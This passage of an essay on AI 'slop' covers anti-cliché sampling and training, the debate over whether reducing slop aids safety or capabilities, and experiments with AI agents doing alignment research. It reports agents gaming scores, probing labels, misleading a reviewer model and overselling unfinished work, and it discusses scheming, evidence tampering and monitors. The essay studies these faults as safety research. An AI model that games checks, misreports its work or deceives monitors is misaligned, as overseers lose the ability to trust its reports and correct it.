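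Other methods change how models are trained. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including one that keeps good but rare responses when selecting training examples and another that explicitly rewards novelty. But more variety is not always the right goal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's output can vary more than the text it should imitate, depending on the model and the dataset.

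### Rewards learned from editors

Professional editors may be less attached to familiar phrasing than ordinary raters, and their edits show exactly what they dislike. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained reward models on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs paired with expert-edited versions. In each pair, the edited version was presumably better, and both versions had quality scores from 1 to 10. The models predict the preferred version and the scores.

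Their best reward model chose the better text in 74 per cent of the pairs in a benchmark of 4,729 judgements. GPT-4o scored 41 per cent, worse than guessing, because it usually preferred AI writing to human writing. But a program that only detects AI text scored 65 per cent, so many of the pairs can be judged correctly just by recognising which text a human wrote. When people wrote both texts, the reward model chose correctly 67 per cent of the time, about the same as OpenAI's o1. On the pairs involving edited paragraphs, the reward model scored 73 per cent and the detector 57 per cent.

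Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained models to find weak phrases in a draft, rewrite them and insert the changes. They generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts and used the reward model to choose the best. Nine experienced writers ranked the chosen edit, a random edit and the first draft. The chosen edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. This is better evidence than the benchmark because the writers compared only AI texts, so they could not rely on recognizing which text a human wrote.

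Editing did not supply missing ideas. When prompts contained only about 30 words of content, the models' median scores from a retrained reward model were between 4.8 and 6.6. With detailed content, the newest models reached about 7. Writing students given the same details scored 8.6, although the researchers had also trained the reward model on paragraphs by students and prize-winning authors, labelled as good. Some text is therefore generic because the writer or the prompt provided little content.

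### Blocking stock phrases

A developer can also stop a model from using particular phrases. The obvious method, token banning, forbids the first token of a phrase. If "catatonic" starts with the token "cat", banning it also removes every other word that starts with that token. Paech and colleagues' sampler waits until the whole phrase appears:

1. The model writes as usual while a program compares the text with a list of unwanted words, phrases and sentence patterns.
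2. When one appears, the program goes back to its first token.
3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a setting between 0 (no ban) and 1 (in effect a complete ban).
4. It discards candidates that are far less likely than the best one, and the model chooses again from the rest.
5. If the model chooses the same token again, the program lets the phrase stand, which prevents an endless loop.

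The last two steps allow a banned word when nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", 0.0005. With s at 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "mural". If the program requires candidates to be at least a tenth as likely as the best one, it discards "mural". The model can therefore write about tapestries when asked, and will usually avoid the word elsewhere.

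The sampler's repeated backtracking cut the model's generation speed by 69 to 96 per cent with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 patterns. Paech and colleagues therefore used the sampler's corrections as training data for a second method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO). Each training example contains the text before a banned phrase, the phrase's first token, and several acceptable alternatives to that token. In one example, the rejected token is "Elara" and the alternatives include "Nadia" and "Freya".

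A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. FTPO minimises

L = L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃.

L₁ pushes the scores of the alternatives above that of the rejected token. Each alternative has the weight (m − Δ)/m, limited to between 0 and 1, where Δ is its lead over the rejected token and m is the target lead. By default m is 2, so an alternative that leads by 1 gets half weight, and one that leads by 2, which makes it about seven times as probable as the rejected token, gets zero weight. L₂ penalises large changes to the scores of these tokens, and L₃ keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. The constants λ₂ and λ₃ set the strength of these two terms.

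The usual alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also trains on preferred and rejected outputs, but it keeps pushing them apart and can damage the model's other writing. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with each method on the same examples and a list of 8,000 patterns:

| | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality | Quality of long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
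| Original model | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

The sampler removed all the patterns and slightly raised the quality score, whereas token banning cut the score to 28. With a list of 2,000 patterns, FTPO lowered Gemma's accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 59 to 56 per cent, and it removed only two thirds of the banned patterns from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

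Language models gave all the quality scores. The writing-quality scores in the table came from GPT-5, which had agreed with Shaib's editors about slop no better than chance. GPT-5 can probably detect the repetition and spelling mistakes that token banning caused, but small differences in its scores mean little. Paech and colleagues call for tests with human raters. Their method may also lead to new clichés, because a model that can no longer write "Elara" may overuse another name, which someone would then have to add to the list.

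### Better style and reliability

None of the style methods checks whether a statement is true. An editor's reward can be higher for a well-phrased false claim than for a clumsy true one, and the Antislop sampler will replace an overused phrase in a made-up quotation but leave the quotation in place. Keeping human text in the training data may still improve accuracy. If rare facts disappear from the data, a model has to guess them, as it does with birthdays it wasn't trained on.

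*On Slop*, by a blogger who drafts posts with Claude, describes an attempt to remove both bad thinking and the style of AI writing. A program counted signs of that style, while several models each checked the reasoning for one kind of fault. In a test on 40 paragraphs, the blogger preferred the revised versions to a single rewrite by a leading model and liked them about as much as the human originals. The blogger was the only judge and rated only style and overall appeal, so the test can't show whether the paragraphs became more accurate.

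The two faults often occur together, so the blogger thinks readers are rational to avoid text in the recognisable style. If so, removing the style removes a warning. Suppose that 30 of 100 reports are careless, and that stock phrases appear in 80 per cent of the careless reports and 30 per cent of the careful ones. A reader who checks only the 45 reports with stock phrases finds 24 of the 30 careless ones. If a style tool removes the phrases from every report, a reader who checks 45 at random finds only 13 or 14 on average.

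The figures are invented, and the danger is inferred from how readers might use style, with no experiment here to support it. The danger would be smaller if careful writers used AI as often as careless ones, because the phrases would then be a weak sign of carelessness. But *Verbalized Sampling* cites psychological research suggesting that people find text more truthful when it is easy to read, so a smoother version of a false report could be more convincing as well as attract less checking. Researchers could test both effects by giving reviewers the same flawed reports with and without stock phrases and counting the errors they find.

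### Value for safety and capabilities

Better style adds little to what a model can do, but companies will pay for it. Shaib and colleagues cite an estimate that writing accounts for about 28 per cent of ChatGPT use. Safety researchers have little reason to help improve style, and some reason to worry if better style makes bad research proposals more persuasive.

Variety improves capabilities more than safety. In one experiment, *Verbalized Sampling* trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions written by GPT-4.1. Questions from ordinary prompts lowered the model's average accuracy on three tests from 27.2 to 26.1 per cent, while questions from verbalized sampling raised it to 32.7 per cent. Developers who rely on synthetic data will want such gains whatever safety researchers decide.

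In alignment research, more varied text could help a team avoid relying on several versions of the same idea. But the usual measures of variety compare texts but not the assumptions behind them, so experts would have to judge whether two proposals really differ. A laboratory could also let reviewers read the unpolished drafts and apply style tools only to work that has passed review.

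## Whether less slop helps safety more than capabilities

Almost any method that reduces slop also makes AI models more useful to people building stronger AI. Demski accepts this but thinks safety researchers should often share such methods. Several commenters on his post think sharing them would take away time the world needs before stronger AI arrives.

### The case for sharing

Safety researchers who follow the principle of differential progress ask whether a piece of work speeds up safety more than dangerous capabilities. In *Anti-slop interventions*, Demski calls this test too simple. He compares AI development to a large group crossing unfamiliar ground. Nobody can leave the group, so everyone will probably share the same fate. If most of the group thinks jumping off cliffs is a good idea, a wise member won't tell them where the nearest cliff is, but much other information about the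 terrain is worth sharing.

He assumes that the leading laboratories will race ahead whatever safety researchers do. He thinks the race has no precise finish line, and that human extinction would come after people had made many mistakes. Less sloppy AI would help everyone make fewer mistakes.

One critic asked why reducing slop would not just make everything happen sooner and leave less time to react. Demski replied with an analogy to a reckless teenager who runs everywhere and will sooner or later run off a cliff. Magic shoes could make the teenager faster but also improve reaction time, perception of obstacles and even wisdom. They might hasten the fall or let the teenager stop just short of the edge. Demski would hand over the shoes if the aim is to raise the chance that the teenager reaches adulthood. He would withhold them if the aim is only to prolong the teenage years, or if the teenager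 has no chance of reaching adulthood either way.

Demski also gave a more concrete story, in which a researcher invents a way to make a language model use what it knows in almost every context where it applies, but keeps it secret to avoid speeding up capabilities. Two years later, a new model proposes safety measures that are extremely convincing but inadequate, and the whole field adopts them. If the researcher publishes the method then, nobody pays attention. After a few more rounds of development, humanity is extinct. If the researcher had published at once, AI would have advanced faster, but the new model would have assessed its own safety proposals realistically. Demski admits that the invention is unrealistically good.

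The story works only if the method loses its influence while it is secret. Another commenter doubted that it would, because a researcher could demonstrate a large efficiency gain on small models and the labs would listen. This commenter preferred to share such ideas with a few trusted people and bring the ideas to the labs in the last months before AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly. Demski thought that plan was doomed, because training runs keep getting more expensive and outsiders will find it ever harder to do anything significant. The commenter conceded that it would be hard to tell when those last months had come.

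### Whether slop is only weakness

Demski's most persistent critic in the comments argued that slop isn't a separate problem, because an AI that produces slop is almost the same thing as an AI that doesn't work very well. On this view, Demski is proposing to build much smarter AI right away so that it can solve alignment, which few safety researchers would accept. The critic thinks the main obstacle to dangerous superintelligence is that AI can't yet understand complex subjects coherently and correctly, and that removing slop amounts to giving it this ability.

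Demski answered by picturing all tasks on a map, with easy tasks at the centre and harder ones further out. A model's competence covers the centre and spreads outwards as AI improves. If the model extrapolates well, its competence falls off gradually, but if it extrapolates badly, there is a cliff, where it does one task almost perfectly and fails completely at a slightly different one. Cliffs are dangerous because people test a model on tasks they can check and assume that its competence continues beyond them. A model that cannot detect its own blind spots makes the same mistake when it works on its successors. Demski conceded that better extrapolation would probably also make the area of competence grow much faster.

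Later experiments suggest that slop is partly separate from a lack of capability. Damani and colleagues made a small model far better calibrated with hardly any change in its accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers to factual questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also far more wrong ones. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, more capable agents were no less likely to say their review was complete after missing files.

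But all three results concern whether a model admits what it doesn't know or hasn't done. The critic's description fits the method in Demski's story much better, since that method would improve nearly everything a model does.

Another commenter suggested that an AI could understand whatever is needed to speed up safety research without understanding every subject that would make it dangerous. It might even be enough for the AI to produce many new mathematical ideas for a human researcher to sort through. Demski thought that the models of early 2025 already had enough knowledge to help with his proofs, and were worse than useless only because they were geared toward making their answers look good.

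### Counting the months

A commenter who tried to reconstruct Demski's argument gave the example of an intervention that might make abilities that help safety research arrive three days sooner and dangerous abilities arrive one day sooner. The critic replied that both would arrive sooner by the same amount, because they are the same abilities.

The difference is easier to see in months. Suppose that AI will start to give substantial help with safety research in 24 months and will become dangerous in 30:

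| | Help arrives | Danger arrives | Time to prepare with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Three months for one | Month 21 | Month 29 | 8 months |
| One month for one | Month 23 | Month 29 | 6 months |

If reducing slop advances safety work by three months for every month it advances capabilities, the time to prepare grows by two months. If it advances both by one month, the time to prepare doesn't grow, and the danger arrives a month sooner. The critic remarked that safety researchers who want more helpful AI on those terms could stop work for six months and then resume.

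A ratio above one for one does not guarantee a gain. People also do safety research before AI can help them, and the intervention cuts that period short. Suppose AI help makes safety research m times as fast. If an intervention brings help forward by a months and danger forward by b, the total amount of safety research done before the danger arrives changes by

m(a − b) − a,

measured in months of research without AI. The period with help grows by a − b months, each worth m, and the period without help shrinks by a months. At three for one the change is 2m − 3, which is positive if AI makes research more than 1.5 times as fast. If help comes forward by only 1.2 months for each month of danger, AI has to make research more than six times as fast. At one for one, a month of research is lost however good the help is.

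The critic also argued that there was no point in hurrying to improve extrapolation. Nobody will build a superintelligence that is bad at extrapolating, so the improvement has to come at some point, along with its costs and benefits. Bringing it forward helps only if it lengthens the time between the improvement and superintelligence. That would require a second obstacle to superintelligence that exists today but will be mostly gone in 20 years.

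The timing of careful models could matter if computing power is what limits progress towards superintelligence. If they arrive while chips are scarce, laboratories can use them for safety research before anyone has enough computing power to train a superintelligence. After another decade of building data centres, laboratories could do both at once. The critic believes that the world already has far more computing power than a superintelligence would need, but acknowledges that many people disagree. People who consider computing power the limit may also think that only more of it will make models extrapolate better, in which case Demski's kind of research could not bring the improvement forward.

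### When avoiding a mistake is worth a lost month

The timing calculation leaves out Demski's main concern, which is that a laboratory might accept a false solution to the alignment problem, as in Wentworth's scenario.

Suppose laboratories have a 30 per cent chance of accepting a false solution, that doing so is always fatal, and that things go well half the time when they avoid this mistake. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent. Now suppose an intervention lowers the chance of accepting a false solution to 25 per cent but brings the danger forward by a month. If losing that month lowers the chance that things go well without the mistake from 50 to 49 per cent, the overall chance rises to 0.75 × 0.49, or nearly 37 per cent, and the intervention is worth it. If it lowers that chance to 45 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 34 per cent.

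Demski's critics dispute the fall from 30 to 25 per cent, arguing that people who want to race ahead can find reasons for confidence without AI's help. One commenter cited Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who, in the commenter's view, already wrongly believes he has solved the alignment problem. The same commenter thought it hardly mattered whether early AI systems fail to solve alignment by producing slop or by saying "I don't know", because somebody will build superintelligence either way.

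Demski concedes that an honest "I don't know" helps only if laboratories act on it. In the example, suppose the intervention turns 5 percentage points of false solutions into honest admissions of failure, and an admission the laboratory ignores is as fatal as a false solution. If each lost month raises the risk by one point, the intervention is worthwhile only if laboratories would act on at least 29 per cent of the admissions. If each lost month raises it by five points, the intervention isn't worthwhile even if they act on all of them.

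The figures are invented, but they show that two people can agree about how dangerous slop is and still disagree about whether to share a remedy. Someone who expects the heads of AI companies to ignore bad news from their own models should agree with the critics. Demski himself says that sharing a remedy does harm in any future where slop is not what kills people, and that no remedy should greatly increase the risk of scheming.

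### Testing for general capability

Nobody has measured by how many months an intervention advances safety or capabilities. But researchers can measure whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability, and Richard Ren and colleagues did this in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They combined dozens of models' scores on common capability benchmarks into one number per model, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Then they calculated how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with this number.

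*Safetywashing* found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capabilities. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A company could therefore present the ordinary progress of its models as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to. For calibration, the result depended on the measure. The average squared error of a model's stated probabilities fell as capability rose, partly because it also depends on accuracy. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy was much less closely related to capability.

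These models are now old, and a correlation across models does not show what a particular intervention would do. For example, a training method could improve a model's TruthfulQA score without making it more capable. Anyone who proposes a remedy for slop could test this more directly by reporting how much the remedy changes scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, as well as how much slop it removes.

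### Greenblatt's differential argument

Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research post on Claude Opus gives two reasons why slop might harm safety more than capabilities.

One reason less slop might help safety more than capabilities is that safety research is harder to check. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought that apparent-success-seeking harmed safety work only modestly more than capabilities work. He expects the difference to grow as companies remove the faults that cost them money and leave the rest. The models' apparent lack of effort on conceptual tasks already does much more harm to safety than to capabilities, especially to work on overall strategy.

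Slop also makes a model less useful than its abilities allow, so a lab needs a more capable model to get the same help. Greenblatt thinks the chance of scheming, and the damage it could do, depend mostly on a model's general abilities and less on how hard it tries. Getting honest effort out of an existing model would therefore give safety researchers more help at a similar level of risk. This argument counters the view that slop is only a lack of ability, at least where the model could have done better.

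Greenblatt thinks people will have to hand nearly all safety research to AI systems soon after those systems reach a certain level. The hope is that the first systems trusted with this work will make sure the next ones are aligned too, and so on. But judging whether the next system is safe is a confusing task with no reliable check, so he expects slop to be worst there.

### Slopolis and the forecasts

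Greenblatt describes several caricatured futures. In Slopolis, the biggest safety problem is that even very capable AI systems do poor but good-looking work on anything that is hard to check or that experts disagree about, and they may not recognise that it is poor. In Hackistan, they cheat blatantly, and people often find out afterwards but can't train the cheating away. In Schemeria, AI systems scheme and get caught. In Lurkville, scheming systems wait undetected, so from the outside it looks just like Easyland, where good behaviour in training carries over to everything else.

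In early 2025, Greenblatt thought the world might be heading for Hackistan. By April 2026, he considered Slopolis more likely when AI begins doing all AI research and development. Current models do much of their reasoning in readable text and have no hidden long-term memory, which makes scheming harder. He thinks developers will probably change that before AI reaches that point, and if they do, he would worry much more about Schemeria and Lurkville. He says his concern is close to Wentworth's, but he is more hopeful that some AI company employees would notice the problem and that remedies would help.

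He also gave about a 70 per cent chance that within a year the behaviour he had seen in Claude Opus would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45 per cent chance that it would be virtually gone. The forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so better results on the old tasks would not show whether he was right. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

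The year ends in April 2027. Since the forecasts, Smyth's team and METR have published results showing that false claims and cheating were still occurring in mid-2026, even in newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. I think this counts somewhat against the 45 per cent forecast, although Smyth's team designed its tasks to provoke false claims. It is weaker evidence about the 70 per cent forecast, because a fault can be common in such tests without being a main obstacle in daily use.

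### What companies will fix by themselves

AI companies lose money when a model says it has finished and hasn't, and they want to automate their own research, so they have strong reasons to reduce slop. Greenblatt expects the forms that are easy to notice and measure to improve reasonably quickly. How much this helps safety depends on the method:

| How companies improve their models | Effect on safety work that is hard to check |
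|---|---|
| Better training data for capabilities work that is easy to check | Perhaps little |
| Models that are extremely good at raising easily measured scores | None |
| Better supervision of tasks on which people mostly agree | Helps with parts of it, but not enough to hand it over to AI |
| Methods that make good habits carry over to all kinds of tasks | Mostly or fully solves the problem, unless the models are scheming |

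Companies don't have a strong commercial incentive to pursue the last of these, because they can sell an excellent coding agent even if it writes worthless alignment plans.

Some commercial remedies could be dangerous. Companies may train models directly on the work they do for customers, since they want to improve that work. A model trained on long real-world tasks might learn to care whether anyone discovers its shortcuts, and a sufficiently capable one might start tampering with the evidence. Inoculation prompting would work less well here, because developers could often add the instruction only after the model had done the work.

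Companies also tend to keep the training methods that produce the best-behaved products. According to Greenblatt, this favours models that cheat in training but show no sign of it in use. A scheming model would behave this way, and so might some harmless ones. A fall in customer complaints is therefore weak evidence that a company has removed the underlying fault.

Commercial pressure may also affect what companies say about their models. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less aligned than Anthropic's published reports had led him to expect. He attributes part of the gap to his unusual tasks and part to Anthropic having improved the models against its own measures. An incentive to understate the problem might explain some of the rest, but he has no direct evidence of it.

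He concludes, more narrowly than Demski, that safety researchers should leave ordinary software engineering to the companies and try to make AI useful for conceptual research, where its work is hardest to check. He thinks work on the easier cases would mainly help companies earn more, which he considers bad because it speeds up capabilities. He sees more promise in persuading companies to move some effort from pure capabilities research to reducing slop. But he isn't confident about this advice, since companies might neglect even the faults that cost them money.

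### Who would pay for each intervention

Greenblatt's test is whether somebody else would do the work anyway. The table applies this test to the main interventions against slop. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence for each intervention, and no study has measured them.

| Intervention | Would companies pay for it anyway? | What it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of code | Yes | Capabilities |
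| Evaluations of conceptual research | Mostly not | Safety |
| Tests of whether agents report their work honestly | Partly | Safety |
| Rewards for admitting doubt | Yes, where customers notice errors | Both, and safety somewhat more |
| Rubrics and verifiers for law, medicine and mathematics | Yes | Capabilities |
| Critics trained on alignment arguments | Mostly not | Safety at first |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes, and Anthropic already uses it | Safety |
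| Consistency checks used only for evaluation | Partly | Safety |
| Methods that make a model use all its knowledge everywhere | Yes | Capabilities |
| Formal proofs and software tests | Yes | Capabilities |
| Measures against generic text | Yes | Neither very much |

The one-for-one objection applies to work that companies would pay for anyway, because safety researchers can at most make it happen sooner. Evaluations of conceptual research are a better use of their time, and publishing them reveals little that would make a model more powerful. Critics trained on alignment arguments are harder to judge, because their training method has other uses. Their developers could publish how well the critics find planted flaws, and share the training method only with laboratories that have said what they would do if a critic rejected their plan.

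## Slop in AI-run alignment research

If AI systems do most alignment research, someone still has to decide whether the next AI system is safe enough to use. In Wentworth's scenario, a lab gets this decision wrong because it trusts research that only looks good. Three experiments from 2026 tested how well AI agents do alignment research or similar work.

### Putting a number on safety

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, make Wentworth's worry more precise in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps people study the next one and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their successors. The estimate also has to be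 calibrated.

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents are not scheming, and they set aside the case where research fails and everyone knows it. The remaining danger is an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong.

Such an assessment depends on tasks that are hard to check, including deciding what the experiments mean. A full test would be too dangerous, so researchers measure substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests, and judge how much these show about the system's behaviour in use.

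Another difficulty is combining the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming, and that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the chance of scheming is 20 per cent beforehand, and a harmless model always gets a reassuring result while a scheming one gets it half the time, ten independent results would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.02 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, and a scheming model would then always get a reassuring result too, the ten papers lower the chance of scheming only to about 2.5 per cent. Ninety more papers that rely on the same theory would hardly lower it further.

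Human researchers make such mistakes too, but the paper gives four reasons why those of AI systems may be harder to catch:

- **Selection against reviewers.** Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not look for it.
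- **Arguments people cannot judge.** A method for aligning a superintelligence may rely on concepts that people can't follow.
- **Correlated errors.** Agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes.

The sheer volume of AI research would make all of this worse, because reviewers would have to hurry.

The evidence for the four reasons is uneven. The programming half of the 2024 experiment with human evaluators supports the reason about selection, and the AI judges that erred on largely the same questions support the reason about correlation. The file name example is only an illustration, and a program can search for mistakes like that once reviewers know about them. The reason about arguments that nobody can follow is still a prediction.

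In most sciences, later experiments expose errors of judgement, but in alignment research they could come too late to correct an overly optimistic safety assessment, as in Wentworth's scenario.

### Whether earnest agents would be enough

Joshua Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, answers the objection that people who can't solve alignment will only train AI to repeat their own bad ideas. He would reward agents for how they reach conclusions, including whether they change their minds when the evidence changes and identify the important uncertainties. Graders wouldn't need to know the answers, as long as they can recognise good ways of finding them. Developers would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, so that agents gain little by agreeing with the graders.

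For this to help with alignment, the habit has to carry over to questions that nobody can grade. Clymer argues that the ability to do such research will carry over eventually, since agents that can't handle complex tasks are not yet catastrophically dangerous. It is less certain that agents will report what they find. He expects them to if they start out "not egregiously misaligned", meaning they mostly work in earnest, as people do, and if they stay that way as the work gets harder. Agents might monitor one another for signs of decline. He doesn't claim that agents will be earnest by default, and he considers this assumption the plan's main weakness. An agent that wanted only human approval would look honest in training.

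A commenter objected that many states lie between earnest work and scheming. The models Greenblatt described seem to be in one of them, since they oversold their work but apparently had no plan to deceive anyone. If Clymer's condition excludes such models, developers have to remove most of the slop before relying on his plan.

Clymer proposes withholding post-2020 data from agents and testing whether they can forecast later events and rediscover later findings. A good result would show that agents can do research, but would be weaker evidence that they report honestly when nobody can check.

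Agents could speed up safety research before anyone trusts them to do it alone. Another commenter guessed that agents able to complete week-long machine-learning tasks, but without interesting ideas of their own, could make the research five to ten times as fast. The reply was that too little of the work consists of such tasks. Even if the agents took no time, they would have to do 90 per cent of the work to make the research ten times as fast.

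### Three kinds of research

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), describes three kinds:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment | Prospects for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | They check whether a measure improves | Lowering a model's rate of reward hacking | Best |
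| Empirical | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether a weak model can supervise a strong one | Fairly good |
| Conceptual | They think and argue about it | Overall strategies and safety cases | Worst |

Whether research counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense doesn't depend on how much original thought it takes. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he wouldn't count it because experiments could test its predictions. Philosophy and long-range forecasting do count, and people in those fields often disagree for a very long time.

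Carlsmith expects that a safe superintelligence will require conceptual research. But he is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts without major conceptual advances. They could do it mostly through a lot of empirical research, much of it automated. The same kind of research could help them find better ways to judge conceptual work. For instance, they could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still grade, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems that nobody can grade.

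Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful about that last step, because nobody can directly confirm the prediction on the problems that matter. They think the step would require either a much better theory of how training carries over or a better way to evaluate the hard problems themselves. The two sides are closer on the safety assessment. Carlsmith says combining many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk is partly conceptual work. He hopes people can do most of this work for the first expert-level AI researcher. Bowkis and colleagues worry about how well people can do it once agents supply much of the evidence.

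### Agents with a score to raise

The most impressive results so far come from problems where progress is measured by a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the agents look for ways to train a larger model on these labels so that it outperforms the small one. The agents score 0 if the larger model only matches the small one, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

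Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit as many attempts as they liked, so some of that score may come from selecting lucky results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, two areas the agents had not used to develop it. The second-best method worsened performance on code. When the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

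The agents also found ways to cheat, none of which the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents found the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But tests on somewhat different data would not have exposed all of them, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code datasets also did well on the harder questions meant to test generalisation.

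In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten faults in small open models. For each fault, five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested each for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A reviewer model rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

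The researchers measured progress as "safety headroom closed", the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one that a method removes:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.7 closes 25 per cent of the headroom, the gap between 0.6 and 1. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the percentages of headroom closed on them. Closing 80, 80 and 10 per cent gives an overall score of 40 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of about 57, so an agent gained little by neglecting the hardest benchmark.

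| Fault | Behaviour | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a substitute for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately "knows" is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
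| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

The agents made the least progress on sycophancy, concealed uncertainty and hallucination, the faults closest to slop. The benchmarks, and often the target models, differed from fault to fault, so this ranking is only suggestive.

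For every fault, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues further tested the trained models with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents new situations to provoke the fault and another scores the worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every fault and length of conversation. This is the strongest check because the researchers had not used Petri to choose the methods. In a separate trial, optimising against only one benchmark did not produce a method that generalised.

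The check on general ability was much weaker, because it rejected a method only if a score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points or more. Accuracy in following detailed instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but a fall in all ten is unlikely to be chance. Some of the methods that improved safety may therefore have made the models less useful.

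For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, after working for up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see their results and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. By the calculation in the worked example, the best of 150 equally good methods would look more than 2.5 standard errors better than it was. The researchers see the experiment as evidence that people should choose the measures, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

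A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight, the agent misled the reviewer model about a forbidden plan. The team notes that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 per cent on the Petri audits, close to the released model's 72 per cent. But in this trial Sonnet 5 had been optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

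### Agents without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

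The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. But both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was that the agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested six approaches, mostly on artificial changes to the data, and rejected them all within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it began to argue that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. An agent that reasoned this way in a safety assessment could try six tests for scheming, find no evidence of it, and conclude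 that the model was not scheming.

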